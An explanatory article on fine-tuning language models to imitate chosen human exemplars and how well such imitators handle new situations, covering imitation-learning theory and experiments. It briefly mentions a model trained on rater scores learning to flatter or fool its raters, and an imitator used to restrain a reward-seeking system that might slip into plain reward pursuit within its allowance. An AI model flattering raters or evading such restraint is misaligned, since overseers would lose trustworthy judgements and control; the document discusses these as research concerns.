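# Training AI models on chosen examples of human reasoning, and how they handle new situations

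## What it means to train a model on chosen examples of human reasoning

Imitation learning trains a computer system to do what a demonstrator did, without a separate score for success. To apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, developers collect examples of good answers and adjust the model until it produces similar answers to similar questions. They mostly use it to teach general skills, such as following instructions or working through a mathematics problem. But they can also pick particular exemplars, which are people or pieces of reasoning that seem worth copying. They hope that a model trained on these exemplars will still reason well about subjects the exemplars don't cover.

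That hope matters a lot because nobody can write a demonstration for every problem in advance. An adviser that judged well only on problems people had already worked through well would be of little use on new ones.

### How a model learns from demonstrations

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, from a forum argument to a medical lecture, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller, selected set of texts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), these texts are demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the wanted behaviour, usually questions with their answers.

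The procedure itself hardly changes between the stages. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats SFT as the same exercise as pretraining: the model predicts the next token, and only the text is different. Written as a formula, SFT looks for the parameters $\theta$ (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) that achieve

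$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ is a question, $y$ is the demonstrator's answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of that answer, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives to the token the demonstrator wrote. Training adjusts the model to make the demonstrator's next token as probable as possible at every point in every answer.

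The logarithm is used for convenience, because the probability of a whole answer is a product of many small numbers and logarithms turn that product into a sum. A model that guesses uniformly at random among 32,000 tokens gives the right one a probability of 1/32,000, whose logarithm is −10.37. The logarithm rises to −0.69 at a probability of one half and to 0 at certainty, so training pushes the total up towards zero.

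Only errors in the answer count towards the total training error. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a request for the square of 2, followed by "The result is 4." The model reads the whole text, but only its errors in predicting the last sentence change its parameters. It therefore learns to answer as the demonstrator did, but is not trained to write the request.

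The formula measures only how closely the model reproduces the demonstrations, not their truth, good sense or consequences. Reproducing a bad habit therefore raises the score just as much as reproducing a good one. Every token has the same weight, so the step an argument depends on counts no more than a favourite figure of speech. If the demonstrator wrote out a reasoning trace, meaning the steps that lead to the answer, the model learns to produce similar steps. *RASFT* (2026) points out that an expert's written solution is only one possible path to the answer, but SFT treats it as the path to follow.

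The main alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things and receives a reward for results. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine why the strongest fine-tuning results come from training a reward model on a dataset, for instance of human preferences, and then using its scores for RL. Fitting the data directly would be simpler, and passing it through a reward model can only lose information. They find most support for the explanation that some problems have answers that are easier to check than to produce. For these problems, a reward model that checks answers is simple to learn, and RL can limit its search to models whose answers it scores highly.

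Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on RL, says more bluntly that SFT teaches form, while RL against a program that checks the answer teaches judgment. Verma uses "judgment" to mean passing a unit test or matching a known result. Few questions about how to live or how to govern can be checked this way, so it is less clear what RL would offer there.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose training data are all public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a further stage of 100 billion tokens strengthened skills such as mathematics and coding. The smaller of the two reasoning models then went through SFT on about 2.27 million demonstrations, a third of them from a single collection of mathematics problems. The team gathered the questions and had models, rather than people, write the reasoning, so "imitation" in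 current practice often means one model imitating another. The last stages were preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL.

After SFT alone, the larger Olmo model scored 66.2% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It scored 78.1% after preference tuning and an extended run of RL. But contest mathematics is close to what the demonstrations covered, so these scores are weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of problems.

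According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), all of this later training used about 45 billion tokens, which is under 1% of the pretraining text. Even a large collection of one person's letters, at a million words, would equal only roughly one part in four or five million of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Xiao and Zhu describe a common explanation for why fine-tuning works with so little data, which is that the base model already has the abilities and the demonstrations activate them. If that is right, a model fine-tuned on one person's writing is still overwhelmingly the product of other people's text, and its good answers on a new subject may owe little to that person.

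### Leong's proposal: a separate model for each wise person

The clearest proposal to use imitation in this choosy way comes from the AI safety researcher Chris Leong, in an essay that AI Impacts (2024) published as a prize-winning entry in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, suggests that a laboratory pick a number of people it considers wise and fine-tune a separate model on each. The candidates could be philosophers, scientists, policy advisers or good communicators, depending on the use. The draft plan runs from broad text to narrow:

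1. Train a model on internet text.
2. Fine-tune it on clean text, so that it stops producing occasional rubbish.
3. Fine-tune it on the kinds of output the developer wants, such as articles and chat logs, even if their quality is low.
4. Fine-tune it on high-quality text, such as published philosophy essays and conversations in which people seriously try to answer the question.
5. Fine-tune it on the writings of everyone whom the laboratory has identified as wise.
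6. Make a separate version for each of those people, either by further fine-tuning or with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that sits on top of a shared model.

Leong would ideally use no RL, though he grants that this might not be possible. He also says he does not know enough about training the largest models to tell whether the plan is good. He points out that a later step can undo an earlier one. Because wise people also chat idly, step 5 would bring back the idle chat that step 4 had pushed out. To fix this, he suggests starting each text with a label, such as "serious discussion", and using the same label when consulting the model.

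The move from broad to narrow has a precedent in game-playing. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes an agent that learned the video game StarCraft II from recorded matches, first imitating every match in the collection and then only the top-tier ones. Training on the best matches alone would have given the agent better examples but fewer of them, and it would have handled unfamiliar situations less well. Using two phases was a way to get some of both benefits. Leong's steps follow the same logic, but a laboratory looking for wise people has no wins or player rankings to go by and has to use its own judgement. Whether anyone can make that choice well is disputed.

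Leong would keep the advisers separate rather than train a single model on all the wise people, because he worries that principles which are wise within one person's outlook can become foolish in a mixture. Warren Buffett may give wise advice on getting rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual development, but these could be two different paths, and half of each might be worse than either. The user could instead consult several advisers, who could debate a question or discuss how a principle applies to the case at hand. If one adviser gives bad advice on an unfamiliar problem, the others limit the damage. Leong is most optimistic about a swarm of advisers that organises itself, with no fixed procedure for debate. He also expects the advisers' visible disagreements to make users less trusting, which he considers an advantage.

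Leong compares this plan with three alternatives. One, the "direct approach", trains a single model to be wise, using demonstrations and then RL on human raters' scores. This is the standard way to train AI, and Leong calls optimisation very powerful, but he worries that a model rewarded for seeming wise to raters may learn to flatter or fool them, because wisdom is contested and takes years to show. An imitator only has to get right what a certain person would say, which can be checked by asking that person if they are alive. Leong calls the direct approach's ability to handle new situations "debatable", because merging many raters' views might broaden the model or might just give it inconsistent data.

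The "principled approach" would develop a deep theory of what wisdom is and build a system that gives advice based on it. Leong thinks a complete theory might handle new situations best, but he doesn't expect anyone to finish one, and a partial theory would have huge blind spots. His last alternative, the "scattergun approach", keeps a fixed stock of wise sayings and anecdotes and uses past users' ratings to train a model to pick the ones likely to help. He rates this approach rather poor in new situations because the stock can't grow to cover them and users get little help applying what they receive.

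For imitation his verdict on the same point is "likely very good".

### The claim about unfamiliar cases

That verdict rests on an idea that Leong offers as a "potentially useful frame". When a laboratory selects a figure, it selects a way of reasoning about the matters that figure dealt with. Leong claims that it also selects a way of reasoning out of distribution, that is, about cases that differ from the examples in some way that matters. How good the reasoning is on strange cases should therefore depend on how well the laboratory has chosen. He adds that the choice of figure also brings a way of judging whether a case is strange in the first place, since some people quickly notice when a case is outside their experience, while others carry on as before.

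He expects this to work for two reasons. First, people invent new principles when the old ones don't fit, and he expects a model that imitates them to do the same. Second, he thinks the task is easier than it looks. Imitation needs only people who were wise in some context and a way to adapt their advice to the present one, whereas the direct and principled approaches need an account of wisdom for all times and places. The simulated advisers can help work out among themselves how to adapt the advice.

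This claim is plausible for people, and anyone who has chosen a doctor or a mentor has relied on something like it. For it to hold for models, the exemplar must be good at handling strange cases, the surviving record must show them doing so, and the model must learn how they handle such cases, not just their vocabulary. Leong's reasons mostly support the first condition. His appeal to adaptation also comes close to assuming its conclusion, since adapting an outlook to circumstances its owner never met is the skill in doubt.

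Leong asks readers to treat his ratings of the four approaches as "essentially hot-takes", and he presents no experiment with them. His entry won third prize, $4,000, out of 90 entries. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, one judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, valued the survey of approaches more than the case for imitation and was not convinced that imitation is the best of them. Leong put less emphasis on imitation in the revised version.

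### Four kinds of new situation

Suppose, for example, that a developer fine-tunes a modern base model on the letters of an eighteenth-century physician, then asks it whether doctors should edit the genes of a human embryo. The letters say nothing about genes, but suppose they include a careful discussion of smallpox inoculation, which was new and disputed at the time. In it, the physician explains what he had seen for himself, whose reports he trusted, and what risks he would take with a healthy child.

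One possible model has learned that way of weighing something new and applies it to the embryo. Another has learned only the physician's prose style and uses it to express opinions about gene editing from the web pages in its pretraining data. Both might predict the next word equally well in every letter he wrote, in which case the training formula would not favor either one. The second model might also write as if it were familiar with a subject that should have seemed very strange to the physician, which bears on the part of Leong's claim about noticing unfamiliarity.

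How hard the test is depends on what "new" means, and the word covers at least four different things.

A new situation can mean a new question in a familiar field, as when the physician treated hundreds of fevers and someone describes one more patient to the model. A developer can test this by keeping some of the physician's letters out of training, giving the model the cases they deal with, and comparing its answers with what the physician wrote. Leong recommends withholding data in this way for historical figures. The test is useful, but it mostly covers this mildest kind of novelty.

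A new situation can be a question from a new field, such as a question about a bank failure or the design of a bridge put to a model trained on a physician's reasoning. Some of the physician's habits, such as distrust of second-hand reports, may carry over to the new field, or he may have reasoned well about patients but badly about money. His reputation in medicine is not enough to tell which. This can be tested only if he also wrote about the other field.

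Using the model in a later period raises a different problem. The question may be an old one, such as how to treat a fever, but doctors now have germ theory and antibiotics. Reasoning that was sound on the physician's evidence now leads to bad advice, so the most faithful imitation of him is no longer the most useful. The developer has to decide whether the model should answer as the physician would have in his own day, or as he would if he knew what doctors know now. Letters may survive to check the first kind of answer against, but not the second.

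Finally, the exemplar's own concepts may not settle the case. Suppose the physician could learn all of modern genetics. He has firm views on his duty to a patient, but his concept of a patient never had to cover an embryo or the descendants who will inherit the change, and more facts would not settle whether it should. He would have to decide that himself, and two equally faithful copies of him might decide differently. This is the main reason the embryo question is hard for the model, though the question also comes from a later period than the physician's. A living exemplar could be asked, but might have no answer until the question came up.

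## What the theory of imitation learning guarantees and where the guarantees stop

SFT scores a model on text that the demonstrator wrote. When the model writes its own answer, it continues its own words, and after one bad sentence it may be continuing text that the demonstrator would not have written. People who train robots and driving programs met this problem well before chatbots existed, and most of the theory of imitation learning comes from their field. Its central term is "policy", which means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

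### How small errors compound

Suppose a learner copies a demonstrator through a task of $T$ steps, with a loss of at most 1 at each step. In the situations the demonstrator reaches, the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the steps. One wrong action can take the learner to a situation absent from the demonstrations, where it may incur the maximum loss at every remaining step.

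To bound the damage, look at the learner's first error. Until that moment it has done what the demonstrator would have done, so the chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error rate for that step. Whatever happens from there on can cost at most $T$. The rates average $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$, and

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \cdot T \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

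With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, the bound is 25, half the task's maximum total penalty. If each error added a penalty only at its own step, the total would be 0.5.

The cost reaches 25 only if all the errors fall on the first step, so that half of all attempts go wrong immediately and lose all 50 steps. If an error is equally likely at every step, the worst expected cost is about 11. The bound stops being informative for long tasks, because at 500 steps it is 2,500, although the cost can't exceed 500.

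Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in earlier work. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that on some problems the total error does grow with the square of the length. One example, which they credit to Kääriäinen, closely resembles text generation. A system learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to work from its own predictions. At a 1% error rate over 50 items, their formula gives about nine mistakes instead of half a mistake.

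Most wrong tokens are harmless. If the physician wrote "fever" and the model writes "ague", this is an error under the theory, but the patient is no worse off. A false step early in a reasoning trace is more harmful because every later step relies on it.

### Asking the demonstrator again

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects demonstrations in the places where the learner actually ends up:

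1. Train the learner on the recorded demonstrations.
2. Let it act, and record the situations it reaches, including those it reached by mistake.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the collection, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The extra cost is then roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is 2, the bound for the 50-step task is 1 instead of 25. If some mistakes can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound grows with $T^2$ again. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a kart-racing game, with a human demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator.

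Step 3 rules the method out for a dead exemplar. The physician's letters show how he continued his own writing, but not how he would have corrected a letter that a model had got wrong partway through. A historian could supply those corrections, but the model would then learn the historian's idea of the physician in the situations where the letters give no guidance. A living exemplar could supply them himself, but he would have to correct the model's drafts over many rounds.

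### When recorded demonstrations are enough

For developers who can't go back to the demonstrator, there is better news from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Behaviour cloning is plain imitation from a fixed set of recordings, which makes SFT one form of it. The older analysis counts wrong actions one at a time and then multiplies by the length of the task. Foster and colleagues train with the logarithmic score, the same score that SFT uses, and compare whole sequences of actions. Their bound on how far the learner falls short of the demonstrator is, up to a constant,

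$$\frac{R \,\log N}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $N$ is the number of policies the learner could end up with, and $R$ is the most reward a whole attempt can earn. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. If every step can earn up to 1, however, $R$ equals the length, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length. It grows with the square of the length if the learner has a separate policy for each step. Language models use the same parameters for every token, so the more favourable case applies to them.

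The shortfall did not grow with the length of the task in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. It was also largely independent of length in a small test of language generation, though Foster and colleagues call the language results more nuanced.

A person's letters fit most of the theorem's conditions poorly. The demonstrator's policy must be among the $N$ candidates and must be deterministic, meaning that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. People's choices vary, and the physician was unlikely to write the same letter twice. For demonstrators whose choices vary, the quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case when every step can earn reward, although a condition much like being able to recover from errors removes it.

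The size of $N$ also limits the guarantee. Suppose the model has 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each and the developer has 300 letters. Counting every possible setting of the parameters gives a $\log N$ of about 78 billion, and dividing that by 300 gives a bound too large to exclude anything. The theorem is useful here only if pretraining has already narrowed the candidates to a tiny fraction of those settings, which may well be true but does not follow from the theorem.

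All of these results, including DAgger's, also concern a single task, in which the learner starts from the same kinds of situation as the demonstrator and is scored by the same reward. The guarantees therefore cover the next fever patient but not a bank failure or an embryo.

### What the demonstrator could see

Even on familiar ground, a record can leave out what the demonstrator was responding to. Luca Weihs and colleagues named the result the imitation gap. Write $s$ for everything the demonstrator could see and $o$ for the part of it that the learner sees. The policy that best fits the demonstrations is then

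$$\pi(a \mid o) \;=\; \sum_{s} P(s \mid o)\, \pi^{*}(a \mid s)$$

This is the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$ averaged over all the situations that look alike to the learner.

Suppose the physician's letters often mention only "a fever of three days". At the bedside he felt the pulse and looked at the tongue, and on that basis he bled 70% of these patients and gave the other 30% Peruvian bark. A model trained on the letters learns to recommend bleeding for a random 70% of such patients, because the letters leave out the signs he used to decide. More letters of the same kind would only make its estimate of the 70% more accurate.

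Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires the demonstrator to be one of the candidate policies, and no policy that reads only the letters can match a man who also examined the patient. The letters also contain few examples of the questions a newcomer should ask, because the writer already knew the answers, so the model may answer immediately when it should ask about the pulse. Developers can reduce the gap by preferring exemplars who wrote down what they noticed, which wise people don't always do.

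### Many policies fit the same record

A finite record also leaves open what the demonstrator would do in cases outside it. Suppose the demonstrator answers yes or no to every case, and 20 cases are not in the record. Then $2^{20}$ policies, about a million, match every recorded answer but differ from one another on those 20. Adding other cases to the record doesn't help with these 20 unless something connects the cases to each other. The learner needs some preference among policies, such as for simpler ones, to choose between them.

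A program trained by imitation may learn a wrong rule that still fits its training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls a common form of this error causal misidentification. In a standard example, a driving program's camera also shows the brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the recorded driver is braking, so the program can learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the driver's recorded actions almost perfectly but fails to brake for a pedestrian. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines the problem as a policy relying on features that accompany the expert's actions without causing them, so that it does well on recorded data and badly in use.

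The confusing feature is often the demonstrator's own last action. People tend to repeat what they just did, so a model given the recent past can score well by copying the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this as a widespread special case of causal confusion. For example, the physician might have prescribed bark in ten letters in a row because of an epidemic, and a model could learn from those letters that one prescription of bark follows another.

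The remedies all require either experiments in the environment or advance knowledge of which feature is misleading, and a collection of letters provides neither. De Haan and colleagues train policies for many different guesses about which features matter, then let them act in the environment to find out which guess is right. They had tested this only in fairly simple artificial settings. Pfrommer and colleagues change the starting state of the system and use the results to decide which features to hide from the learner. The copycat method needs no access to the environment during training, but its designers knew in advance that the previous action was the misleading feature. In the case of the letters, the physician may have trusted only reports from colleagues he had met, all of whom happened to live in Edinburgh. "Trust people you know" and "trust Edinburgh" would then fit his letters equally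 well, but only the first would help in judging a claim about gene editing.

### Imitators that ask when they are unsure

A learner can keep several policies instead of settling on one, and notice when they disagree. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) work out what can be guaranteed about such a learner in a world that never resets, where it can't, for example, crash a car and start again.

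The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far, and uses only those with enough weight. It takes each available action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose the demonstrator is a physician and two models remain. One assigns probability 0.9 to bleeding the patient and 0.1 to giving bark, while the other assigns 0.3 and 0.7. The imitator then bleeds the patient with probability 0.3, gives bark with probability 0.1, and asks the physician with probability 0.6. If both models assigned 0.9 and 0.1, it would never ask.

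Cohen and colleagues tested this on an invented travel agency whose clients leave if their restaurant recommendations stop suiting them. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent who makes the recommendations. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client left.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks questions less often over time, and that events which would have been very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. The second guarantee is attractive because nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance. The guarantee about questions is very loose. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, which can't exceed the expected number of questions. If every model in the travel example starts with equal weight, the limit is about $2 \times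 10^{50}$, while the imitator asked 487 questions. The proofs also require the true demonstrator to be among the models the imitator considers, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic.

A dead exemplar can't answer the questions, but a developer could still measure the disagreement and have the adviser decline to answer whenever it is large. That would supply some of the sense of strangeness that Leong hopes to get by picking the right figure, but it would come from the algorithm and work the same way for a reckless figure as for a careful one. It would also leave the user without advice in the cases that prompted the project.

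An imitator that does answer in such cases may have little to base its answer on. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues show this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), where an imitator restrains a second system that pursues a reward. The second system may depart from the imitator's policy only up to a fixed allowance, measured by KL divergence. Taking a course of action for certain when the imitator gives it probability $p$ uses $\ln(1/p)$ of the allowance. A course that the imitator rates at one in a trillion uses 27.6, and one rated at one in a thousand uses 6.9. An allowance of 10 blocks the first and permits the second.

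When something simple happens for the first time, an ideal Bayesian imitator, which spreads its belief over every explanation that fits the record, has no evidence about how the demonstrator would react. It has to leave a fair amount of probability on many courses of action, including a switch to plain pursuit of reward, so the second system can make that switch within its allowance. More demonstrations barely help, because ten thousand letters about ordinary days contain little evidence of what their writer would do on the first unusual one. The size of a safe allowance therefore grows extremely slowly with the number of demonstrations. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues conclude that developers who use an imitator to restrain another system should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

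### A snapshot of a person

People also change. The physician of 1760 would have read the mortality figures of 1770 and perhaps given up some of his treatments.

A long-standing complaint about imitation is that it limits how capable a model can become. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect a model trained purely by imitation to become more capable than the people it imitates. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter informally give a similar reason for proposing a pessimistic agent, which pursues a reward cautiously and asks a mentor for help less and less often. They think this agent could plausibly outdo the mentor, whereas an imitator would only match him. The limit matters less for an adviser, because someone who could get the physician's own standard of judgement on new questions would be happy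 with it. But it is uncertain whether an imitator keeps even that standard as the world becomes less like the recorded examples.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a model trained on human reasoning may inherit the mistaken methods of its time. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, one trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles when the results went against them. A model that only imitates human reasoning learns the conclusions without interacting with the world, which is how people corrected them.

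Silver and Sutton would have systems learn from the consequences of their actions instead. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working against a program that checks proofs. They also suggest learning from exam results, heart rate and whether a cake tasted good. No signal of this kind settles the embryo question, but their diagnosis can be right even if their remedy fails there. The best objection an advocate of exemplars can make is that some people left a record of changing their minds, so a model can at least see examples of revision. But because of the same underdetermination problem, those examples don't determine whether the model will revise on new evidence or only write in the tone of a person doing so.

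*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a March 2026 essay by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, considers a network similar to a language model that is trained to imitate a program learning the video game Breakout. The training covers the program's progress from random play to competence over a million iterations. If the network's parameters are then frozen and it plays another ten million moves, Byrnes thinks it will not keep improving and discover strategies the program never showed, although the program itself would have. The program improves by changing its own parameters millions of times. The frozen network would have to reproduce all of those changes in its temporary internal activity, which he considers hopeless in practice. He accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it, since it would eventually identify the program's learning algorithm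 and run it.

Byrnes's human example is Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes grants that language models imitate both today's Joe and the Joe of a month later well. He doubts that they can imitate the process that led from one to the other in a way that would carry over to Joe spending years building a new field.

One of the commenters who disagreed with the essay pointed out that a language model reads what it has written, so it can leave notes for itself and build on earlier thoughts. Byrnes answered that a model that had never seen linear algebra in training could understand neither a textbook page on eigenvectors nor its own notes on them, because it reads everything afresh for each token with the same unchanged parameters. The commenter thought RL might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, and to try another when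 one failed, but agreed that current models are bad at this. Byrnes said that nobody had tested the linear algebra case.

Another commenter blamed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, rather than imitation. A third commenter's experiment offers slight evidence for this. They trained a small network of an older type, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate a standard method for learning which of several slot machines pays best. The network was trained on 50 steps and kept learning successfully up to the 100th. So in at least one case, an imitator picked up a learning procedure. But that method needs little more than a running count and average for each machine, which is far simpler than how a doctor learns from years of practice.

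The most useful reply here is that an adviser may not need to learn much. Byrnes allows that future models might match what people learn in a minute or so, and much advice consists of applying what the adviser already knows to a page or two of new facts. As one commenter said about AI research, models learn so much in pretraining that they have little left to learn on the job. A model of the physician doesn't have to spend ten years studying genetics, because the base model has already learned it. But those ten years would also have changed the physician, and neither his letters nor a genetics textbook shows how.

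Better learning algorithms would not obviously close that gap. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that a model loses what it learned in a conversation once the conversation ends, and suggests that methods for storing such lessons in its parameters may be closer than most people assume. Byrnes responds to such proposals that the learning would then come from the added method, not from imitation. An engineer would have chosen how the adviser changes with experience, and after a few years of use the adviser might be very different from anything the physician would have become.

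### What pretraining might change

None of these theorems covers a model already pretrained on most of the internet. Pretraining could reduce compounding error, because ordinary text contains many examples of people catching their own mistakes, and a model can learn from them how to recover from a step the exemplar never took. It would then recover by following other people's habits rather than the exemplar's. Pretraining could also determine which policy the model prefers when the letters don't settle the choice. "Trust people you know" is a far more common pattern in human writing than "trust Edinburgh", so a pretrained model might well learn the right one. But writing in an eighteenth-century manner while holding twenty-first-century opinions is also common, for example in historical novels. Theory can't determine which influence is stronger, so the answer has to come from experiments,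 including those that compare SFT with RL on problems unlike the training examples.

Pretraining may also weaken the one warning signal in this body of work. Suppose a developer fine-tunes ten copies of the same base model on the physician's letters and has the adviser decline to answer whenever the copies disagree. On gene editing, all ten might draw on the same web pages from pretraining and agree almost perfectly, and the developer would mistake that agreement for confidence about the physician's view.

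## Experiments with small sets of worked reasoning

### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how few demonstrations a base model needs. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, and used no RL. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the others. They varied the questions and kept the tone of the answers uniform.

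Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to answer in. This superficial alignment hypothesis, as they named it, is an early form of the explanation that Xiao and Zhu describe for why fine-tuning needs so little data.

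The evidence on unfamiliar prompts was limited. Of 50 prompts that the team examined closely, 43 had a training example in a related format. The team graded 20 answers to prompts without one, such as a request for a stand-up comedy routine, and judged 45% excellent and 35% acceptable, compared with 50% and 38% in the general sample. The sample was small, and the prompts were new only relative to the 1,000 training examples, since pretraining had surely included plenty of comedy.

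It is also unclear what the crowd workers' preferences measure. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems. When GPT-4o judged their answers to new school mathematics problems, it more often chose the LIMA-trained model's answers, although many were wrong. A model that had learned only the physician's prose style might also win such a comparison.

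In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that how well the model predicted text did not track the quality of its answers, so they chose between versions of the model by hand. A model tested on the physician's withheld letters could therefore predict them well and still give poor advice.

### Traces by people and traces by machines

LIMA's examples were mostly finished answers. Later experiments train models on reasoning traces and test them on problems whose answers a program can check, so the results no longer depend on subjective judgment.

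Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried to train a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, to reason at length, try several approaches and check its work. They trained it on reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that already worked this way, and tested the trained model on 256 problems from two American mathematics competitions. It solved 17.1% of them on a single attempt after training on 20 traces, and 19.3% with 50 traces. A specialised mathematics model more than twice its size, which did not reason at length, solved 11.7%.

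Twenty traces can't contain much mathematics, so Du and colleagues think the training changed how the model approaches a problem. Their variations support this. Fifty traces that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as correct ones, at 21.2%, and five traces for each of ten problems worked about as well as one trace for each of fifty. Deleting the ten most common phrases such as "but wait" made little difference, so the model had learned more than a habit of using those phrases. But the same traces did not produce this way of working in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

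Volunteers, all former competitors, then solved the same 50 problems and wrote out their thinking in detail. The solutions went through four versions. The second had headings for false starts and new attempts, the third also worked through special cases, and the fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them. Models trained on these versions scored 5.5%, 5.0%, 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively. Without further training, the base model scored 5.4% when it had 20 machine traces in its prompt. Editing the last human version with a language model raised the score to 10.0% at best.

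The gap is smaller if the model makes 64 attempts and only its most common answer counts. By this measure, the first human version scored 15.2%, close to the specialised model's 16.1%, but using 50 machine traces gave 33.6%.

Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. Several people wrote the solutions, so the style varied a lot for such a small set. People also usually write up a solution after they have found it, and they put conclusions before the steps that led to them. The first reason would support Leong's plan to train each model on one person, although this experiment didn't test a single author. The second is worse for the plan, because people also mostly write letters and essays after they have done the reasoning, and in historical sources the published reasoning can differ greatly from the actual reasoning. Du and colleagues still hope that carefully prepared human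 traces could work.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared the same kinds of trace on smaller models. They fine-tuned each model on human-written solutions, on machine traces with correct final answers, or on machine traces with wrong ones. A larger model from the Gemma family wrote the machine traces. These are the scores of Gemma-2-2B, a model of 2 billion parameters, on competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics (GSM8K) and short programs (MBPP):

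| Training traces | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| Machine-written, correct answer | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| Machine-written, wrong answer | 19% | 40% | 26% |

The untrained model also scores 17% on MATH when its prompt contains four worked examples, so training on thousands of human solutions worked no better than this prompting. All the scores in the table are probably a little high, because Chandra and colleagues report each model's best test result from any point in training.

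They explain the pattern partly by distance. Human solutions use wording to which the model assigns low probability, and its error on them at the start of training was 0.86, against about 0.57 for machine traces. To test this explanation, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding new details. The score on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for the small Gemma model and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter one, both higher than with any other training set. The reasoning was supposed to be the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that the original wording had made the solutions less effective for training. But the paraphrases were only about 3% less surprising to the model than the originals, so something other than distance may have helped, such as a more consistent layout.

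Chandra and colleagues read ten of the traces with wrong answers by hand and found only minor slips in six. They also found fundamentally flawed reasoning in four of ten traces with correct answers. When they replaced all of the good traces with ones full of invented formulas, the score on MATH fell to 8%. Correctness also mattered in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The small model scored 36% after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones.

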